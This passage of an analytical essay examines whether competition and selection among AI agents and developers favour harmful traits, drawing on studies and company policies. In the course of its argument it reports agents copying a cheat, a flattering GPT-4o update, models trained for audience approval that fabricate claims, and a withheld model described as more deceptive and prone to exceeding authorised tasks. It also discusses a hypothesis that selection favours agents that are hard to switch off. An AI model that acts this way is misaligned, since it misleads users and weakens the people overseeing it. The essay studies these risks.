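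Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who had never met would probably also agree more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline, models and questions that researchers choose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

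Models from different developers share mistakes almost as much as models from the same developer do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on two sets of questions. On the easier set, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On the harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger test, 67 models from 21 developers all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. Chen also found that, on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely works better than using the best one. This weakens Hendrycks's argument that the pursuit of accuracy will produce variety.

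Models also resemble each other when there is no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and the other about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. 81% of answers mentioned a river and 14% a weaver, and some answers offered several metaphors.

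Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how the original study measured similarity. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still counted as highly similar because they answered the same request. Pairs in the original study counted as highly similar two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, which suggests that users can restore some of the variety that models lack by default.

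Agreement on exam questions and metaphors may have little to do with which agents spread. Models that make the same mistakes can still differ in price, speed or honesty. In Vaid's experiments, most GPT-4.1 agents copied a cheat that had been accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. That is a large difference in honesty, which could affect whether customers keep an agent.

How much agents differ also depends on how many decisions people leave to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, found that the choices developers made themselves stayed diverse, while those they delegated converged on common defaults, such as 42 as the seed for random-number generators. As people delegate more decisions, less of the variation among agents will come from their users.

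AI agents may remain similar even when they are rewarded for being different. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play games that sometimes rewarded players for choosing the same action and sometimes for choosing different ones. The models were very good at choosing the same action but worse than people at keeping their choices different. A market that rewards specialisation may therefore produce less of it than Hendrycks expects, unless someone deliberately gives the agents different instructions.

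### The family trees of two million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied variation and retention on a much larger scale, using records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a modified model can state which model they started from, and the researchers used these statements to build family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, thirteen were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned (trained further on new data). Only two, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own.

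The researchers measured how similar models were by comparing their descriptions, not their weights or behaviour. Each model on Hugging Face has a list of labels that give details such as its licence, task and languages, and the researchers treated this list as the model's DNA. They turned each list into a vector with one entry per term, giving more weight to rare terms. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the lists have the same mix of terms and 0 if they share no terms. Two other similarity measures gave the same general results, as did comparing model cards, the documents that describe each model. This part of the study used only fine-tuned models, because compressed models rarely have offspring and merged models have more than one parent.

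Members of a family were much more alike than random pairs of models, and the resemblance generally faded with distance in the family tree. This is retention in Lewontin's sense. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random copying errors would not produce. Suppose each offspring has a 15% chance of changing a trait, independently of its siblings. Parent and offspring then match 85% of the time, while two siblings match at most 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). For siblings to match more often than parent and offspring, most offspring must change the trait in the same way. If 80% of them switch to the same new value, parent and offspring match 20% of the time and siblings match 68% of the time.

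Laufer and colleagues concluded that mutation among these models is fast and directed. They found the following trends:

| Trait | Typical change from parent to offspring |
|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of cases, usually becoming less restrictive |
| Task | Differs in 23% of cases, often moving from basic processing towards more specialised uses |
| Languages | Fewer, and increasingly only English |
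| Model card | About half as long, and more often automatically generated |

Some of the licence changes may break the terms of the original licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits explain these trends, but such pressure is not necessarily selection. If most people who fine-tune a multilingual model care only about English, the offspring will list fewer languages even if every model has exactly one offspring. This change belongs in the transmission term of Price's equation. Selection for English would mean that English-only models have more offspring or more users than other models, which a mutation rate does not measure.

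Directed change can reduce variation within a family by making siblings more alike. However, these results describe labels better than behaviour. Further training can make a model more deceptive without changing its labels, and a new licence doesn't affect how a model acts. The trees also leave out closed models and any relationship that uploaders did not declare. The study therefore provides good evidence of retention in how people describe and license models, but only indirect evidence about traits such as curtness or honesty.

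### Does exact copying weaken selection?

The variety among models on Hugging Face comes from people modifying them, since exact copies add none. Boudry and Friederich note that evolution by natural selection requires copying that is accurate but not perfect.

Exact copying limits what selection can achieve. If companies can only make exact copies of customer-service agents A and B, selection can never bring the average conversation below A's 240 seconds. Until every agent is a copy of A, however, exact copying makes selection more effective. If each copy kept only half of the difference between its original and the average agent, the average conversation would shorten by 0.7 seconds in the first month instead of 1.4.

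Exact copying therefore weakens selection only once the existing differences are gone and nobody adds new ones. People are likely to keep adding them while developers release new models every two months and anyone can edit a prompt. Because copying is exact, an engineer who finds a more profitable prompt can also give it to a million agents without losing any of the improvement.

### Does copying from rivals weaken selection?

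Developers also copy from outside their own lineage, by adopting techniques that rivals publish and by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Boudry and Friederich compare this to bacteria picking up genes from unrelated neighbours. They argue that as innovations pass between lineages, descent becomes tangled and natural selection "loses traction".

Developers can combine two lineages by merging the weights of two models, but this is uncommon. In a sample of the most popular models on Hugging Face, Longpre and colleagues found that merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. Techniques and training data probably pass between lineages far more often, but family trees like those of Laufer and colleagues do not record this.

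Boudry and Friederich are right about selection among lineages. If developers borrowed so freely that a new model resembled its predecessor no more than it resembled a rival's model, a lineage could not pass on any advantage. But selection could still act on the practices that developers borrowed.

Suppose ten of a hundred developers train their agents to end conversations early, which is more profitable. Each quarter, every developer looks at one other developer, chosen at random. If the two use different practices, the first developer switches with a probability of 60% if the other's practice is more profitable and 40% if it is less profitable. On average, the share of developers with curt agents then changes each quarter by:

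0.2 × share × (1 − share)

The share rises from 10% to 53% after three years and to 90% after five and a half. This can happen without any developer gaining or losing customers. The lineages are as common as before, but the typical agent has become curt because developers copied the profitable practice more often than the alternative.

If developers had a 50% chance of switching regardless of profits, the share would stay at 10% on average and change only by drift. Copying between lineages is therefore selection on practices only to the extent that people copy what succeeds. Competitors often do this, and Hendrycks gives the example of TikTok, whose rivals started pushing addictive short clips on their own users.

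Borrowing can even make selection more effective. A profitable practice that first appears in an unpopular model may vanish along with that model unless the market leader borrows it. Bacteria can similarly pass genes for antibiotic resistance to other species, so a useful gene can outlast the strain in which it arose.

Distillation is less precise, because it can transfer many traits at once. If a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model to improve its coding, it may also pick up the rival model's curtness, even if curtness didn't help the rival succeed. Curtness would then spread because it accompanies coding skill, and a developer could remove it without losing sales.

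Copying from rivals makes agents more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on later. In the example with a hundred developers, an analyst arriving after five and a half years would find that nine in ten had curt agents and that the developers' market shares had never changed. The analyst might conclude that selection had always been weak, even though selection among practices had made the agents so similar.

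## How far does competition decide which AI agents spread?

Hendrycks's third condition for weak selection is that competition is mild. Some agents would spread faster than others even in a market with room for all of them, but Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, even if the people involved would prefer otherwise. Whether he is right depends on what each competitor gains by choosing one agent over another, and on who can refuse to adopt the more competitive agents without losing too much.

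### Four channels of competition

| Who chooses | What they choose | What tends to win | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Assistants and apps | Answers they like, low prices, convenience | The developer, or users who notice a problem |
| Companies | Models and agents for their work | Low cost, good results, little need for supervision | Managers |
| Developers | Which models to train and release | Capability, early release | Executives and boards |
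| States | Which developers to fund, restrict or buy from | Economic and military advantage | Governments |

A user loses little by giving up a pleasant but unreliable assistant, though one user's choice hardly affects how common that assistant is. The developer can change the assistant for everyone, at the risk of losing users who liked it.

Hendrycks expects competition among companies to reward agents that need little supervision. If an agent has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, its owner may find it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign based on past successes. Staff check the output carefully at first, then stop after months without a correction. A manager could insist on keeping the checks, but the company would then pay for work its rivals had dropped.

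Developers compete on how capable their models are and how soon they release them. An executive can delay a model's release, and how much the developer loses by waiting depends on how close its rivals are.

States affect agents mostly through the rules they set for developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that fears falling behind has a reason not to restrict its developers. Without common rules, a developer that holds back bears the disadvantage alone.

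### Users preferred a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) in check.

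OpenAI's automated tests of a GPT‑4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

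Users' approval first changed the model itself during training, an effect that belongs in the transmission term of Price's equation. It then acted as selection in the trial, where it helped decide which of two finished versions would spread. The case shows that a trait can spread because people like it, even when the developer's own guidelines discourage it.

The episode is weaker evidence about competition. OpenAI did not mention rivals in its account, and a company with no rivals might also have trained its model on users' ratings. Rivals make it riskier to ignore what users like, but the episode doesn't show how much that mattered.

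The withdrawal shows that OpenAI was able to give up a version that had done well with users, and to do so within days. But the flattery was strong enough for people to notice over a weekend. A version that flattered users less might have passed the same tests and stayed in use. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when trials with users look good, which would change what it selects for.

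### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether rewarding a model for winning over an audience also makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two messages for each item. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who commented on each message and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

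They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The prompts had told the models to stay truthful. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Measure | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won against the untrained model | 50% → 50.5% | 50% → 55.9% |
| Sales | Misleading pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
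| Elections | Contests won | 50% → 53.0% | 50% → 54.9% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Contests won | 50% → 57.5% | 50% → 52.4% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a material the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

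The paper's abstract pairs some figures that come from different models or training methods, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained without text feedback and the second from Llama trained with it. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The social media figures do belong together. Qwen won 7.5 percentage points more contests, and its disinformation rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48.

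Llama's misleading pitches rose by only about three in a thousand, which is less than the typical variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. Its social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so seeking attention does not always favour falsehood. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts, misleading pitches and populism rose again (by 18% and 19% on average), but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%.

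The experiment also lacks a control in which the models were trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from the extra training rather than from the audience's preferences. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem in the arithmetic market by including a version without selection.

The gains in persuasiveness carried over to real people. Human raters chose the trained Llama's product description over the original in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. But the raters only said which product they would be more likely to buy. Real customers can find out that the case is not silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish fabrication in ways their simulated audience could not.

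No rival developers took part, and each model competed only for the audience's approval. The results therefore suggest what an audience rewards, but not how strongly a market would push developers to supply it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini in the same way, OpenAI's service rejected the election task because it did not allow training on election content. It had no comparable rule for sales or social media.

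### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also changed their safety commitments because of what rivals might do. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional commitment.

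Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards that more capable models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, a RAND report described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". An executive made the competitive argument more bluntly, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

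Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. An appendix lists what it will do in different situations:

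| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
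| Rivals are close behind or ahead, and some are careless | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

We usually cannot observe what a developer would choose without rivals, but Anthropic has put its answer in writing. It says that it would delay a dangerous model if no rival were close, but it makes no such promise in the last situation, where competition is fiercest. If it behaves as it says, competition will be decisive in exactly the cases that worry Hendrycks. The first situation, in which no rival is close, may also be rare, since Anthropic and OpenAI each release a new model about every two months.

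The collective action argument may be correct. A pause by one careful developer could leave the world worse off, depending on how much the pause slows the others and how much the developer's safety research is worth. But a developer that only wanted to keep selling models could give the same argument, so readers cannot tell from the argument alone how much competition has constrained a developer's choices.

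OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, has a clause that works in the opposite direction. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Critics objected to the clause (Fortune, 2025), but it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and the new version may or may not keep the clause. On 1 September, OpenAI was still assessing models under the April 2025 framework, according to its *Path to Astra*.

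Under both policies, a careless rival can lead developers who would have preferred to be careful to weaken their safeguards. They respond to what the rival might do, so this can happen even if it takes no customers from them, and a study of market shares would miss the effect.

Developers can also copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies built filters like its own against bioweapons requests. Anthropic introduced its filters in May 2025 without waiting for its rivals and found the cost reasonable. Developers could afford the safeguards that spread this way, which supports Anthropic's view that more expensive ones will need collective action.

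### Models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 suggest that developers still have some room to choose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, warns of a security incident during a model evaluation that had affected Hugging Face, and of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later, with stronger safeguards.

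Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The release list at endoflife.date includes a GPT-6.1 dated 29 September, so OpenAI presumably held back only the Astra version.

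OpenAI chose not to release a finished model even though it had strong rivals, which is good evidence against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice. However, OpenAI may have lost less by this decision than it seems, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after the planned release of its predecessor. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and a company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by delaying a new product. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because existing users were using Astra so heavily.

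Customers would also dislike these faults. Few companies want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its authority, so a developer with no interest in safety might have held the model back too. But users liked the fault in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released. The two cases suggest that developers find it easier to refuse a harmful trait when their customers would also reject it. Two cases from one company are weak evidence, though, and OpenAI had changed its testing between them.

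OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that focusing more on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). In its November statement, OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it wants common standards because a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. A developer that can withstand a delay of a few weeks may be unable to withstand a year's delay.

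### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich use older technologies to show that competition need not erode safety, and they note that Hendrycks accepts that this is possible. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Engineers learned more physics and designed better systems, governments regulated airlines, and passengers avoided the ones they considered dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

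Their other example is nuclear power. Early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Instead, nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents. Some analysts now think its safety rules are too strict and have slowed the replacement of more harmful fuels.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or planes, for two reasons. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, whereas general-purpose AI can cause harm in many ways that regulators may not foresee. Engineers also understand why a plane flies but often cannot explain what a deep learning system does.

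They think neither difference makes selfish AI more likely. A system with many uses will go through many kinds of testing and regulation, so people will shape it by many criteria. On opacity, they point out that breeders did not understand genetics either. But breeders could not select against faults they did not see. GPT-4o's testers felt that something was off, but they had no test to identify the problem.

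The examples show that safety can improve under competition, but not that competition caused the improvement. Boudry and Friederich attribute it to demand for safety, strict regulation and liability, and say that competition is compatible with safety if such forces determine what wins. Nuclear power is a particularly poor test of competition because state companies or regulated monopolies have owned many of the world's reactors.

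When a plane crashes, everyone knows which airline operated it, investigators usually find out why, and passengers can choose another airline the next day. The harm is harder to notice when an AI agent gives millions of people slightly worse advice in order to please them, because each user sees only their own conversations and may rate them highly. Competition is likely to make agents safer in the ways that customers can see and care about, such as not deleting their files, and may do nothing for safety in other respects. It also gives no say to people outside the transaction. Unlike airline passengers, who share the risk with the airline they chose, the victim of a scam written by an AI agent did not choose the agent.

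### What economists know about selection among firms

Economists have long debated whether markets select firms as nature selects organisms. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) made the classic case that they do. Critics had objected that businesspeople cannot maximise profits because they do not know the future. Alchian replied that economists do not have to assume that businesspeople maximise profits, because profitable firms survive and those that keep making losses disappear, whatever their owners intended.

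Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, although none of the travellers planned it. Success is also relative, since the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody tries hard. Alchian allowed for deliberate behaviour and thought that firms facing uncertainty would often imitate successful rivals.

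Hendrycks's argument about developers has the same form. Deceptive agents can spread without anyone wanting them if the companies that use them do better. Alchian's point about relative success may also explain why careful developers worry about careless ones. If all developers used a fifth of their computing power for monitoring, none would fall behind the others by doing so.

Edith Penrose objected in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that Alchian could not set human motives aside and still assume enough competition to eliminate unprofitable firms. Animals compete without intending to, because they produce more offspring than can survive, but new firms appear only because people want to make money. Penrose also pointed out that firms try to change their environment as well as adapt to it. An AI developer, unlike an animal, can lobby for a safety rule that would bind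 its rivals, as OpenAI is doing with its proposal for common standards. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological comparison, which he had used only to explain it.

Sidney Winter added in 1964 that firms must keep a habit long enough for a market to favour it, a condition that corresponds to retention. If a firm is careful one year and careless the next, its profits do not make either habit more common.

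Later economists measured how much selection occurs by splitting an industry's productivity growth into parts. For example, two firms might each have half the market, with one producing 120 units per worker and the other 100. Each then raises its output by two units per worker, and the more productive firm's market share rises to 55%. Average productivity goes from 110 to 113. Two units come from change within the firms, and one comes from the shift in market share. This is the Price equation with firms as the population, and the shift in market share is the selection term.

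Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan applied such a method to American factories in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001). Between 1977 and 1987, productivity growth in manufacturing broke down roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Factories became more productive | 48% |
| Factories that were already more productive gained market share | −8% |
| Factories that improved also gained market share | 34% |
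| New factories replaced less productive ones that closed | 26% |

The negative figure means that, on average, market share moved slightly away from the factories that had been more productive at the start. The third row is hard to classify because it combines improvement in productivity with growth in market share. If we divide it equally between the first two rows, change within factories accounts for about 65% of productivity growth and the shift of market share among surviving factories for about 9%.

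The results differ a good deal between industries. In a 2006 study of American shops in the 1990s, the same economists found that nearly all growth in labour productivity came from more productive shops replacing less productive ones that closed. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues (2015) found that in French, German, British and American manufacturing, change within firms mattered much more than selection among them. A firm's productivity relative to its rivals explained little of how fast it grew.

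Inefficient firms can also survive for a long time. According to Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a factory near the top of a typical American manufacturing industry makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Such gaps would close if markets quickly eliminated the less productive factories.

Markets select for profit, which depends on more than efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied simple products such as concrete and ice, for which they could measure physical output and prices separately. Differences in demand affected a factory's survival more than differences in efficiency did. A factory with loyal customers or few rivals nearby could stay in business despite being inefficient. An AI developer could likewise survive with a worse agent if its customers found switching troublesome.

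### What weak market selection would mean for AI

If selection among AI developers is as weak as it seems to be in much of manufacturing, a careful developer could survive for years with somewhat higher costs. If a careful and a careless developer start with equal sales, and the careless one's sales grow by 5% a year relative to the careful one's, the careful developer would still have 44% of their combined sales after five years and 38% after ten. It could not plausibly say that the market forced it to drop its safeguards within a year, unless it expected to lose something other than customers, such as investors, who might withdraw their money long before market shares changed much.

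Competition can have a large effect even when selection among firms is weak, because firms also change to avoid losing. In the early 1980s, Brazilian iron ore began to threaten mines around the Great Lakes in the United States and Canada. James Schmitz (2005) found that these mines' output per worker roughly doubled within a few years, largely because surviving mines changed their working practices. In a breakdown like the one above, most of that improvement would count as change within firms, even though competition caused it. Anthropic's new policy is the same kind of change, which the company made before any rival had driven it out of business.

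The studies also measure selection among firms and factories, not among the tools they use. A company can replace an AI agent much more easily than an owner can close one factory and build another. If many law firms switched to a cheaper agent while their market shares stayed the same, that would be selection among agents, but an economist studying law firms would record the savings as change within firms.

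Findings about factories and shops also may not apply to AI developers. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, so one bankruptcy or merger could matter more than years of gradual change in market share. Productivity studies also cannot show which other traits spread along with profitability. To find out whether markets favour flattery, for example, researchers would need to measure how much each agent flatters its users and how widely people use it, at two or more dates. They could then separate the effect of users moving between agents from the effect of developers changing the agents. Competition could still be responsible for some of the developers' changes, as it was for some of the changes within the iron mines.

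## Which traits does selection favour when it is not weak?

A design-only analysis loses little accuracy under strong selection if selection favours the traits that designers want. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a second version of their arithmetic market, in which tokens were free and agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in this market but fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Both markets used the same model, starting prompt and copying rule. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" in the free-token market and "Silence is mandatory" in the other. An analyst who had read only the starting prompt, which described an arithmetic-answering service, would have predicted the free-token market well but the other badly.

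Selection for short answers in the second market also lowered accuracy, even though the market did not reward wrong answers. This happened because agents that wrote more also got more answers right (the correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment). To predict the direction of selection, we need to know which traits occur together in a model as well as which ones the market rewards.

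### Hendrycks's case for selfishness

Hendrycks accepts that useful, accurate and efficient agents will tend to spread, but expects some harmful traits, such as being hard to switch off, to help agents spread too. An agent that acquires money and influence can also do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it. Agents that limit their own spread by helping others should spread less than agents that accept the help and give none.

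Biologists have found several ways in which helping can survive such competition. Hendrycks argues that four of them are unlikely to protect humans:

| Mechanism | How it supports helping | Why it may not protect humans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | The recipient returns the favour later | Far more capable AIs would gain little from human favours |
| Indirect reciprocity | Helpers earn a good reputation, so others help them | AIs may reciprocate among themselves and leave humans out |
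| Kin selection | Relatives tend to share the genes for helping | AIs resemble one another far more than they resemble humans |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators outcompete other groups | Groups of AIs alone may do better than mixed groups |

Hendrycks also doubts that greater intelligence will make AIs kind. That would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans when AIs apply them, and that AIs choose to act on.

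The argument about reciprocity depends on what humans can offer AIs. Hendrycks points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens but do feed and shelter bees, which are no cleverer, because bees make honey. An AI that outperformed people at every task might still need electricity, computers or legal permission to operate, and people would have something to trade as long as they controlled those things.

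The kinship argument that selection will not favour AIs that help humans is weaker than it looks. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when relatedness times the recipient's gain exceeds the helper's loss. Hendrycks states this condition backwards, but humans and AIs are so distantly related that the error does not affect the conclusion. Relatedness matters because it makes the benefits of helping go mainly to other helpers. Shared descent is one way to do this, but people could also do it by supporting the agents that help them and abandoning the rest.

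Hendrycks does not estimate how large any of these effects would be, so it is hard to tell from the argument whether human preferences would slow, stop or reverse the spread of selfish agents.

### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint. According to Cowen, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and he could not see how a series of verbal arguments supported such an extreme conclusion. Cowen asked for a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics have many, and named two things it should include.

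Cowen's first point was that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, so it is not obvious that they would select ruthless AIs. The second was that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which someone who cannot fully observe a worker's effort sets the pay so that the worker benefits from doing good work. Cowen suggested that such contracts might get the best possible work out of AIs that are indifferent to risk. AIs that dislike risk will do too little work but still a fair amount, and people may stop investing in any that do none.

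Cowen was right that a model should include human choices, but neither human choice nor contracts guarantee a good result. Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was part of the problem. A contract can reward only results that someone can check, and it works only on an agent that responds to payment. Selection still changed the population in the arithmetic market, although the agents there never learned that anyone was paying them.

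### Harris's tree of programs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by Kenneth Harris of University College London, models AI programs that design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. Harris represents all the possible programs as a tree that branches from a single starting program and never returns to an earlier one. Each program chooses which successors to propose, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to those successors.

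If a program has a fitness of 2, the computing power devoted to its line doubles in the next generation, before any adjustment for the limited total. The size of a lineage after several generations is therefore the product of its average fitness in each of them. Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent:

lineage exponent = limit of (size of the lineage after t generations)^(1/t) as t grows

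Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of A's lineage | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Size of B's lineage | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 512 |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2. B's lineage overtakes A's in the third generation and makes up more than 99% of the two lineages combined by the tenth. Someone who tested only A and B, and not their descendants, would have concluded that A was the fitter program.

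A descendant's lineage exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. When all the exponents exist, selection gradually removes branches whose exponents are lower than the original program's. These branches may flourish for a while, but their share eventually falls to zero.

Fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2 and each program designs only one kind of successor, half as fit as itself. Fitness then falls towards zero. Humans allocate the computing power throughout, but they have no better programs to give it to.

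Harris shows that a reserve of old versions can prevent this. Suppose every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If there is also an upper limit on fitness, the average fitness of the population converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach or approach. In the example of declining successors, locking 10% of each program's offspring has the following effect on average fitness:

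| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked copies | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 10% locked copies | 2 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 1.92 |

Average fitness falls at first because most of the new programs are worse. But the locked copies of the original keep doubling, and by the fifth generation they make up 93% of the population. In Harris's model, locked copies of one program or another eventually make up almost the entire population.

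A weaker safeguard, in which each program has some minimum chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees only a minimum rate of long-run growth, and average fitness can still rise and fall forever. The stronger result also fails if fitness has no upper limit, because each new record-breaking program can outgrow all earlier locked copies while most of its own successors are useless. With 10% locking, useless programs could repeatedly make up almost 90% of the population.

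### When deception adds to fitness

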